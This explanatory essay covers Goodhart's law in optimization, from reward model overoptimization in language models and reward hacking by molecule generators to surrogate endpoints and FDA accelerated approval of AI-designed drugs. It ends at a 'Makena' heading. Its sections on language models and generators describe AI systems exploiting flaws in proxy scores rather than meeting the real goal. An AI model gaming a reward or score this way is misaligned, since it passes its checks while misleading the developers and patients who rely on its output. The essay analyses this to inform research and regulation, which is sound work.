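A proxy that tracks a goal well among ordinary candidates usually tracks it less well among the top scorers. If the proxy's errors are all moderate, searching harder still finds better candidates, though their true quality is lower than their scores. But if a few errors are very large, searching harder can lead to worse candidates. Researchers have tested this on language models, simulated environments and computer-designed molecules, mostly using a second computer model in place of the real goal.

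### The best of many candidates

Suppose a chemist wants a potent molecule and has a predictor that estimates potency from a molecule's structure. Let G, the goal, be the true potency and M, the measure, be the predicted potency:

M = G + error

Suppose also that G and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between M and G is then 0.71.

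The chemist scores many molecules and makes the one with the highest M. It is probably potent, but it is probably also one that the predictor overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of the score is real:

expected G = M × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of the winner's score is error. The best of 100 molecules has an expected M of about 3.5 and an expected G of about 1.8. For the best of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The larger search nearly doubles the true potency, so it is worth doing if scoring takes few resources. But half of the apparent gain is error, and the gap between the potency the chemist expects and the true potency also nearly doubles.

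The predictor is also much worse at ranking the best-scoring molecules than at discarding poor ones. Among the top 1 percent by M, the correlation between M and G is only about 0.30. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as selection becomes stricter.

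### Rare but very large errors

Under a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in a molecule's favour turns up about once in 3.5 million molecules. Real predictors can go badly wrong more often than that, for example on molecules unlike any in their training data. Suppose the chemist's predictor also overrates one molecule in 10,000 by 20 units, whatever its true potency. The correlation between M and G barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.70, so an ordinary test of the predictor would probably miss the flaw. But the flaw has a large effect on the molecule that wins:

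| Molecules scored | Expected true potency of the winner, normal errors only | The same, with the rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

A search of 100 molecules will rarely include an overrated one. A search of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, which then ranks first even if it is useless. A search of a million includes about 100, so the chemist is in effect choosing the highest-scoring of those 100.

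El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze other error distributions for the case where G lies between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution does, G improves and then levels off, however high M goes. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, which produces extreme values even more often, G rises and then falls back to the average of a random choice. They call this the strong form.

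The reversal happens because a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score threshold. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among candidates above the threshold, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

They suggest a rough limit on selection for such cases. Even if M and G have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may do harm, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is too pessimistic as a general rule, because when G also follows a power law, so that a few candidates are exceptional, harm can begin at a much stronger level of selection. In one of their examples, it appears only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million.

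As long as the error is independent of G, picking the top scorer is never worse on average than picking at random, because a higher G can only help a candidate win. Serious harm occurs only if the two are linked so that the largest errors favour the worst candidates. In drug development, this would happen if the molecules that moved a surrogate furthest also tended to be the most toxic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses such a link. In its example, the expected value of G falls to its minimum as M increases. It falls faster when the tails are thinner, so tail thickness alone does not show how dangerous a proxy is. When G and the error are both normally distributed and G varies more than the error, the expected value of G keeps rising with M even if the two are linked.

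These cases are constructed, and so is a simulation in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. Their measure underestimated how much the content would change the user's tastes, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The setting that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

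### Training an agent on the wrong reward

Reinforcement learning searches more gradually. A program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a proxy reward and tracked how much true reward the agents earned. They could calculate both rewards because the environments were small and artificial, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. To vary the quality of the proxies, they mixed the true reward with a random one.

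True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In the others it mostly kept rising. Declines were more likely when the proxy was further from the true reward and when optimization pressure was higher.

They explain this geometrically, describing each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in which the agent can move. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a wall, where it cannot take one action more often without taking another less often. It then has to move along the wall in whichever direction still improves the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

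This also suggests when to stop training. As training continues, each further change in behaviour gains less proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues stop when that gain falls below a threshold that depends on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and true rewards. A developer who trusts the proxy less assumes a larger angle and stops sooner. In their experiments this prevented every decline, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. Much of that loss was unnecessary, because four-fifths of the experiments had no decline to prevent. The guarantee against decline also fails if the developer underestimates the angle. Early stopping therefore makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

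### Reward models for language models

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

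They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, as the chemist does with molecules. They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

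- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the loss from optimizing too far. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks when d equals α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than one fitted after all the data were in.

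Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Since the gold score declined, the proxies must have made other kinds of errors besides independent, normal ones, which alone would have let the gold score keep rising with the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

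More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the limit depends on data. The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and kept the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the optimization pressure or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

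The same reasoning applies to the chemist's problem. Comparisons provide information only about the answers being compared, and the best of a set of draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the set grows. Searching harder than the data can support either doesn't improve the result or makes it worse.

The formula accounted for about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in direct proportion to the data fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy could not do. Both experiments measured how a smaller model departs from a larger one, but not how far the larger model departs from people.

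### Molecule generators and control models

A molecule generator is an AI system that proposes new chemical structures, which are usually scored on their predicted activity. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* describes "reward hacking" as the risk that a generator exploits accidental patterns in the score instead of learning what makes a molecule work.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a test for this. They took three public datasets of molecules that laboratories had tested against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and split each dataset in half. On these they trained three predictors of the same type, a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on whether a molecule is active:

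- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generators tried to maximize its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

Three generators raised the optimization score, but the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. If the generators had found features that make molecules active, all three scores should have risen together.

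Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto reproduced the result but disputed its cause in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). They set aside a tenth of the known molecules, added close chemical variants, and compared the predictors on this set. The scores still disagreed, even though no generator was involved. For EGFR, the molecules the optimization model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control model. The datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so two predictors trained on different halves could easily learn different things. When Langevin and colleagues built new tasks on which the predictors agreed better from the start, the failure did not appear.

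Langevin and colleagues are probably right that the gap did not require any special behavior by the generators. But the gap is not harmless, because choosing the highest scorers from a list of known molecules is also selection on a noisy measure and leads to the same disappointment. They also accept that generators may still exploit biases, and that the molecules generators produce tend to be unstable or impossible to make. Neither group tested the designs in a laboratory, and a control predictor can make the same mistakes as the optimization model.

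Docking programs, which estimate how tightly a molecule would fit into a pocket on a protein, provide a clearer example of exploitation. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), a generator called Saturn optimized the docking score alone. With 10,000 docking runs it roughly matched the best scores that four older methods had reached with 400,000, but its top molecules were greasy and unreasonable as drugs. The best molecules from three of the older methods averaged only 0.22 to 0.32 on a standard scale of drug-likeness from 0 to 1, so those methods had probably exploited the docking program too, but with 40 times as many runs.

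*Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) describes an even cruder failure. When the score rewarded solubility in fat, most generators learned to repeat one chemical pattern many times.

Language models can now run this kind of search too. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes models trained to call a scoring tool while they design a molecule. They almost always submitted the molecule with the best score they had seen, and the exceptions mostly met other requirements better. They were trained to do this, but choosing the best score means that the selection mathematics applies to them directly. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* still lists "surrogate misalignment", where the score does not reflect the real biological objective, as a persistent failure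 of generative design.

### Remedies and their costs

Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the generator early, when the control scores from a second predictor stop rising. Langevin and colleagues object that this requires holding back much of the data, which weakens the predictor that guides the search. With a few hundred molecules, it may not be feasible.

A second remedy is to average several predictors. In the chemist's example, four predictors with independent errors would raise the expected potency of the best of a million molecules from 3.4 to about 4.4. But predictors trained on similar data make similar mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, four predictors raise the expected potency only to 3.8, and adding more cannot raise it above 4.0. In a 2023 paper on language models, cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded from experiments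 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also think that combining proxies could make them more robust, but leave this to future research.

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of any candidate whose predicted value is uncertain. Suppose one molecule has a predicted potency of 4 with an error variance of 1, and another has a predicted potency of 3 with an error variance of 0.25. The rule for expected G gives expected true potencies of 2.0 and 2.4, so the chemist should choose the second. The penalty depends on accurate estimates of the predictor's uncertainty, and the most damaging errors occur when the estimated uncertainty is low.

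Other methods keep the search close to molecules that chemists already know. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) builds new molecules from fragments of known active ones. On a standard measure of distance, its designs for the enzyme GSK-3β were 6.9 from the known active molecules, compared with 28.6 for REINVENT, an earlier generator. For molecules meant to block two enzymes at once, the distances were 25.5 and 36.8, so the method helped less on the harder task. Predictions should be more reliable for molecules close to the training data, but these distances do not measure whether the predictions were right.

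*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* describes a method that limits the search to molecules for which every predictor is reliable. The regions where each predictor is reliable may barely overlap when there are several properties to predict, so the method adjusts how strict each limit is and looks for the best balance between reliability and predicted performance. The generator produced molecules that scored well but were unpromising when it lacked suitable limits, whereas its designs included known inhibitors of the target when the limits were in place. This result is encouraging, though a search confined to familiar chemistry is more likely to rediscover a known drug.

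All such limits reduce novelty, which is a drawback because a company usually wants a molecule that nobody has made before. The limits may also offer little benefit over stopping the optimization sooner. When Gao and colleagues penalized their language model for moving away from its starting point, the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty, though they warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

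Measuring the finalists in a laboratory is more expensive, but it does not depend on the predictor's estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose the chemist makes the 100 top-scoring molecules out of a million and measures each one accurately. With normally distributed errors, the most potent of the 100 has an expected G of about 4.6, compared with 3.4 for the top-scoring molecule and 4.9 for the most potent molecule in the whole million. With the rare large errors, nearly all the finalists would be overrated molecules of ordinary potency, but the measurements would show that they were overrated.

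*From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) tested selected computer-generated molecules against GSK-3β. This kind of test can show whether a generator finds active molecules. To measure overoptimization, a laboratory would also have to test molecules from earlier in the search and compare predicted with measured activity at each stage.

Such tests still measure activity and not benefit to patients, and they would have confirmed that torcetrapib blocks CETP.

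## Whether AI drug designers would make surrogate failures more common

AI drug designers would make surrogate failures more common if they improved faster at moving biomarkers than at choosing biomarkers that matter to patients. There is almost no direct evidence on this yet, because no AI-designed drug appears to have been approved based on a surrogate endpoint.

### What AI designers optimize today

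AI drug designers mostly optimize properties of the molecule, such as how tightly it binds to a target protein, how strongly it acts on that protein and how toxic it is likely to be, rather than the surrogates that regulators accept. Researchers at Westlake University in China, for example, searched a library of 49 billion compounds for a COVID-19 drug. Laboratory screening picked out more than 100, an AI model narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine showed superior activity, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Over the next two years, the team used AI to help make the best molecule more potent and less toxic.

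A molecule that a model scores highly must still work in cells and animals, be tolerable in people and change a biomarker in patients before a regulator will consider approving it. Laboratory tests therefore catch many of the errors that arise when a search algorithm exploits flaws in the model's predictions. A molecule that was wrongly predicted to be potent will usually fail in a test tube, which costs the company money but doesn't mislead the FDA.

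The score an AI designer optimizes is much closer to the surrogate when the surrogate directly reflects what the drug does to its target. A more potent drug against lipoprotein(a) lowers lipoprotein(a) further, and a better exon-skipping drug produces more dystrophin, so a designer that optimizes potency against such a target is in effect optimizing the surrogate too. The link is looser for a surrogate like progression-free survival, which also depends on how the tumour adapts.

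Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that most companies use AI to design molecules against known targets, while fewer use it to find targets. Spending on AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, according to McKinsey figures in a Reuters article carried by KSL, and is concentrated on molecule design rather than on showing that a drug will work in patients.

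### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and Mprosevir

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar and half of patients die within three to four years. Insilico's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue and chose the protein TNIK as the target. It then generated candidate molecules and improved them by reinforcement learning, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

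Rentosertib's phase 2 trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites (*Redefining drug discovery*). It measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, this had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Existing drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity, so an average gain is striking. But the trial divided its patients among placebo and more than one dose, and groups that small can produce such a result partly by chance.

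The phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, who will take rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks. Its main endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Lung capacity is a biomarker, so if this trial leads to an approval, rentosertib could become the first AI-designed drug approved on a surrogate. The trial also records the time until each patient's disease first progresses, but it is too small to show whether the drug prevents deaths. If participants died at the usual rate for the disease, about 50 to 65 would die within the year. With that many deaths, the trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the drug cut the death rate by about half.

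Insilico Medicine also promotes a much weaker surrogate. It says rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, computer models that estimate age from biological measurements. A clock that predicts who will die soon may not show whether a drug delays death, as with CD4 counts in HIV.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. Takeda expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients, about 70 percent of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo (HealthDay's *AAD* (2026)). Clear skin is a clinical endpoint because patients can see and feel psoriasis, so an approval would provide little evidence about surrogates.

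Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is also open to dispute. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, told Reuters that human genetics had pointed to the target and that machine learning helped "polish" the molecule. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

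China has gone further. In September 2026 Westlake University announced that the Chinese regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, the COVID-19 drug from the library of 49 billion compounds. According to the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2024), the drug's phase 3 trial aimed to enrol 1,350 people, and its main outcome was how long they took to recover from 11 symptoms. Recovery time is a clinical endpoint, and the amount of virus was only a secondary outcome, so this approval probably did not depend on a surrogate either.

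### Success rates in early trials

Phase 1 trials test safety and dosing, usually in 20 to 100 people, while phase 2 trials give the first real indication of whether a drug works. The best-known count of AI drugs' results in these trials is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded (about 87 percent), compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry historically. In phase 2, only 4 of 10 succeeded. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives these sample sizes.

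Jayatunga and colleagues considered the 40 percent phase 2 success rate of AI drugs comparable to the historical average. The data company PitchBook compared it with a current industry average of 29 percent and saw an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten trials are too few to settle this, because even if AI drugs had a true success rate of 29 percent, at least four of ten would succeed about a third of the time.

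Newer figures show the same pattern. Roland reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programs at small biotechnology companies succeeded in phase 1 over the most recent three years, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI. But phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups. He cautions that the number of programs was small.

One interpretation is that phase 1 tests the molecule and phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI has become good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not reduced the risk that acting on a given target won't help patients. This would fit the amplification argument, but the phase 1 advantage may not come from better design. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programs work on familiar biology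 and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Much of the data also comes from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes.

Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, accepts that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate. He said in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that this is mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

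Some drugs developed with AI have failed in familiar ways. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its efficacy goals in 2023, and Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. These failures emerged before approval, but a surrogate failure is harder to catch because the drug looks successful on the measure regulators use.

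### Why better molecules could mean more failures

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidates against a surrogate, and 100 of them would help patients. If 80 percent of the helpful drugs and 20 percent of the rest improve the surrogate enough to pass, then 80 helpful drugs and 180 unhelpful ones pass. About 31 percent of the drugs that pass would help patients.

Now suppose AI designs stronger molecules, so that 95 percent of the helpful drugs and 60 percent of the unhelpful ones pass. That adds 15 helpful drugs and 360 unhelpful ones, and the share of passing drugs that help patients falls to 15 percent. Few helpful drugs are added because most were already passing. Many of the unhelpful ones had been failing only because they were too weak to move the surrogate, and a stronger molecule can move it and still not help patients.

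The table adds three variations:

| Scenario | Helpful drugs that pass | Unhelpful drugs that pass | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, 100 helpful, pass rates of 80% and 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The same candidates, pass rates of 95% and 60% | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Ten times as many candidates, pass rates of 80% and 20% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 200 of 1,000 helpful, pass rates of 80% and 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
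| 200 of 1,000 helpful, pass rates of 95% and 60% | 190 | 480 | 28% |

These rates are invented to show what the argument depends on. Testing more candidates multiplies the number of failures but doesn't change the share of passing candidates that are helpful. If AI also chose better targets, that could offset the effect of stronger molecules. With pass rates of 95 and 60 percent, about 22 percent of all candidates would have to be helpful, instead of 10 percent, to bring the share among those that pass back to 31 percent.

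AI seems likely to increase the number of drug candidates. Insilico Medicine nominated nine for development in the first eight months of 2026, a company record, and PitchBook says AI lets small companies pursue more candidates without higher costs. Investors are also putting more money into the field. BioSpace reported in November 2026 that Isomorphic Labs had raised at least $7.7 billion without yet testing a drug in people.

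### New mechanisms and shared mistakes

AI may also find targets that no earlier drug has acted on. Past trials provide the least evidence about a surrogate's reliability when a drug acts on a new target. Zuojun Xu, who leads the rentosertib trial, said that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Lung capacity may still predict benefit for a TNIK drug, but experience with other drugs cannot establish that. Most AI programs use known targets, so this concern currently applies to only a minority of them.

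Software can also choose the wrong target. A protein that is more active in diseased tissue may be causing the disease, but it may equally be a result of the disease or part of the body's repair response. Molecular data from patients often cannot distinguish these possibilities. Human researchers make the same mistake, but if many companies use similar models trained on the same papers and databases, they may all make it at once and produce a group of drugs that fail for the same reason.

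The best available example of a model making the same mistake as experts in the field is the forecast for pelacarsen, a drug that lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 percent but did not prevent heart attacks. BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and models the drug's effects in them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before anyone knew the results. Like most cardiologists, it predicted that pelacarsen would succeed. Bragi Lovetrue, a co-founder, later said "we got the mechanism wrong" and explained that the model had not allowed for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. The company arrived at that explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs testing on another drug.

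BioinvestGPT's other five forecasts were right, and two of them suggest that such models do more than repeat what experts believe. It predicted that ziltivekimab, which strongly lowers a marker of inflammation, would fail to protect the heart. It also predicted failure for Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran, which many investors had expected to succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11 percent of the time, so the record is promising but very short. Two of the six drugs had a large effect on a cardiovascular biomarker but no benefit to patients, and the model was right about one of them.

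Models can also underestimate a drug's chances. BioinvestGPT forecasts that a Biogen drug will fail in lupus. Diana Gallagher, who leads Biogen's clinical development in immunology, replied that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a model trained on past trials may tend to predict failure. If she is right, relying on such models could also lead companies to abandon drugs that work.

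### AI that reads the endpoint

AI can also affect how surrogates are measured. In MASH, a liver disease involving fat, inflammation and scarring, pathologists grade small samples of tissue under a microscope, and the FDA accepts improvement in these biopsies as grounds for accelerated approval. Pathologists often grade the same sample differently, so the FDA has qualified a tool called AIM-NASH to help them. It was the first AI-based drug development tool the agency had qualified, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, an account of a February 2026 meeting.

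AIM-NASH acts as a second reader alongside a pathologist, which should mainly make biopsy grading more consistent, so fewer drugs would pass or fail by luck. But consistent grading does not show that improvement in a biopsy predicts fewer liver transplants or deaths. If the software misreads a tissue change caused by a new drug, it will make the same mistake in every treated patient, whereas the errors of many pathologists might partly cancel out.

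At the same meeting, Lauren Brady, of the drug company Genmab, doubted whether an AI tool validated in one cancer would remain accurate in another, or for drugs that work in a different way. She was discussing tools that measure tumours on scans, but her concern applies equally to tools that read biopsies. An AI that designs drugs and an AI that assesses their effects could also share errors if developers trained both on the same images. A company might then select molecules that change how tissue looks to the software more than they change the disease, though there is no sign that anyone has done this.

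More sensitive measurements allow smaller trials, which are more likely to miss rare side effects. Larry Schwartz, a radiologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, presented evidence that tracking the rate of tumour growth could detect a drug's effect in far fewer patients than progression-free survival requires. Halving the random variation in a measurement cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter. But a side effect that affects one patient in 100 has about a 75 percent chance of appearing at least once in a trial with 140 people on the drug, and about a 30 percent chance in a trial with 35. A more sensitive surrogate also lets a company prove a smaller change, which is less likely to matter to patients.

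Brady's doubt, Lovetrue's admission and Thomas Fleming's older warning about applying a surrogate to a new kind of drug each support part of the argument that AI will make surrogate failures more common. None of the three makes that prediction, which is an inference from their points and from the experiments on overoptimization.

### Reasons to expect fewer failures, or no change

An AI designer can score a million molecules on a computer, but a company will give only a few of them to patients, and each trial takes months or years. This limits how strongly the designer can optimize for a surrogate measured in patients. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten candidates lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. Even laboratory testing is slow. One of Insilico's cancer projects generated and tested a little over 90 molecules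 in about six months, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026).

This is the best reason to doubt that the results from language models and molecule generators will carry over to approval surrogates, but it is an inference and may not hold for long. If trial simulators became good at predicting how a molecule would change a biomarker in patients, a designer could run them any number of times and optimize a predicted surrogate directly. Alex Devereson of McKinsey says drugmakers are only "dipping their toes" into such simulations. Michael Levitt, a 2013 Nobel laureate in chemistry, said at BioShanghai Week that there are no good computer models of patients, but that he would not be surprised if phase 3 results became predictable within five years, City News Service reported.

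AI might also prevent failures by predicting side effects. Several of the worst surrogate failures happened because the drug did something the surrogate didn't measure, and some of those effects were detectable in a laboratory. Torcetrapib, for example, made adrenal cells release more aldosterone, and an AI designer could learn to avoid molecules that do this. Predicting effects that nobody has thought to look for is much harder. The good phase 1 results are only weak evidence that a drug has no such effects, because a trial with fewer than 100 people cannot detect a modest increase in deaths. Avoiding side effects also would not have prevented the failure of pelacarsen, which apparently had other causes.

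Optimists expect simulations to stop doomed drugs earlier. Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, suggested that by 2027 to 2029 it may no longer be ethical to put patients in a trial that will probably fail. PitchBook expects AI to raise a drug's overall chance of success from about 8 percent to 18 percent. QuantHealth sells simulations, and PitchBook's estimate assumes that the early results will persist. Plump disagrees with both, saying that nobody is close to making "definitive predictions" with AI. According to City News Service, an August 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* claimed that much of the field has become good at modelling data but has not proved that the models lead to better decisions about drugs.

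AI could also find better surrogates by combining scans, blood tests and genetic data, but these may still not predict what a drug will do for patients. Tumour DNA in the blood shows the difficulty. In pooled data from more than 20 trials, patients whose levels fell lived longer, but a drug's effect on tumour DNA was at first only weakly related to its effect on survival, according to Friends of Cancer Research. The researchers attributed this mostly to patients switching treatments. A drug's effect on clearing the DNA altogether was a much better predictor of its effect on progression-free survival, accounting for about 77 percent of the variation, but progression-free survival is itself a surrogate. A marker discovered by AI would need the same kind of evidence from randomized trials, which would still have to wait for patients' outcomes.

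A final objection is that surrogates have failed for decades without AI. Chemists designed the antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST by ordinary methods, and doctors, companies and the FDA all accepted the reasoning behind them. The underlying problem is therefore one of biology and evidence, and removing AI would not solve it. But if AI makes it faster to design drugs that improve the wrong measure, companies could well produce more of them.

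The number of surrogate failures will probably rise if AI leads companies to develop more drugs and regulators keep accepting the same evidence. It is much less certain that failures will make up a larger share of approvals. The risk seems greatest for surrogates that closely reflect the drug's target, such as levels of blood lipids or an engineered protein, because stronger molecules change these most reliably.

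### What would settle the question

The most direct test would compare confirmatory trials of AI-designed drugs with those of other drugs approved on the same surrogate. To distinguish a success rate of 31 percent from one of 15 percent, researchers would need roughly 105 drugs in each group. The FDA granted 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in the five years from 2013 to 2017. At that pace, collecting 105 AI-designed drugs would take more than a decade even if AI designed every new drug, and the confirmatory trials would take several more years.

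Researchers could get an earlier answer from phase 2 and phase 3 results. If AI-designed drugs improve biomarkers more often than other drugs but do no better on clinical endpoints, that would support the amplification argument. If they do better on both, AI is probably helping to choose targets as well as to design molecules. Researchers would have to compare drugs for the same disease and separate familiar targets from new ones, since AI companies may be picking easier problems.

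Forecasts could be tested even sooner, because results for two stronger lipoprotein(a) drugs, olpasiran and lepodisiran, should arrive in 2028 and 2029. If BioinvestGPT and its competitors publish forecasts for these trials in advance, the results will show whether their models have learned from pelacarsen. Forecasts would be most useful for drugs that clearly improve a biomarker, because surrogates often fail to show which of those drugs will help patients.

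## Rules that could keep surrogate-based approval reliable

Since 2022 the FDA has had stronger powers to make companies test a drug after accelerated approval and to withdraw it if it fails. Cancer drugs that fail these tests already leave the market faster than they used to. But most of the rules require FDA staff to deal with one drug at a time, so the rules would be harder to apply if many more drugs arrived that improve a surrogate.

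### Conversions, withdrawals and delays

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that half converted to traditional approval, after a median of 3.2 years. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. Asianet Newsable gives a conversion rate of half to two-thirds and a withdrawal rate of 13 to 22 percent.

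In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were behind schedule. Pralatrexate (Folotyn) is an extreme example. The FDA approved it for a rare lymphoma in 2009, before any confirmatory trial had started. Doctors began to use it routinely, which made patients harder to recruit, and the trial is now expected to finish in 2030.

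For cancer drugs, the average time from accelerated approval to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of this improvement may not be real. If the drugs are grouped by when the FDA first approved them, recent drugs with slow trials are not yet in the average. The number of withdrawals is better evidence of a change. Six cancer uses were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been withdrawn since then. Much of that increase began before Congress changed the law.

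Even a fairly quick withdrawal can come late for patients. Voxelotor (Oxbryta) received accelerated approval for sickle cell disease in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin. Pfizer withdrew it five years later, after patients taking it had more of the painful crises the disease causes.

### Makena

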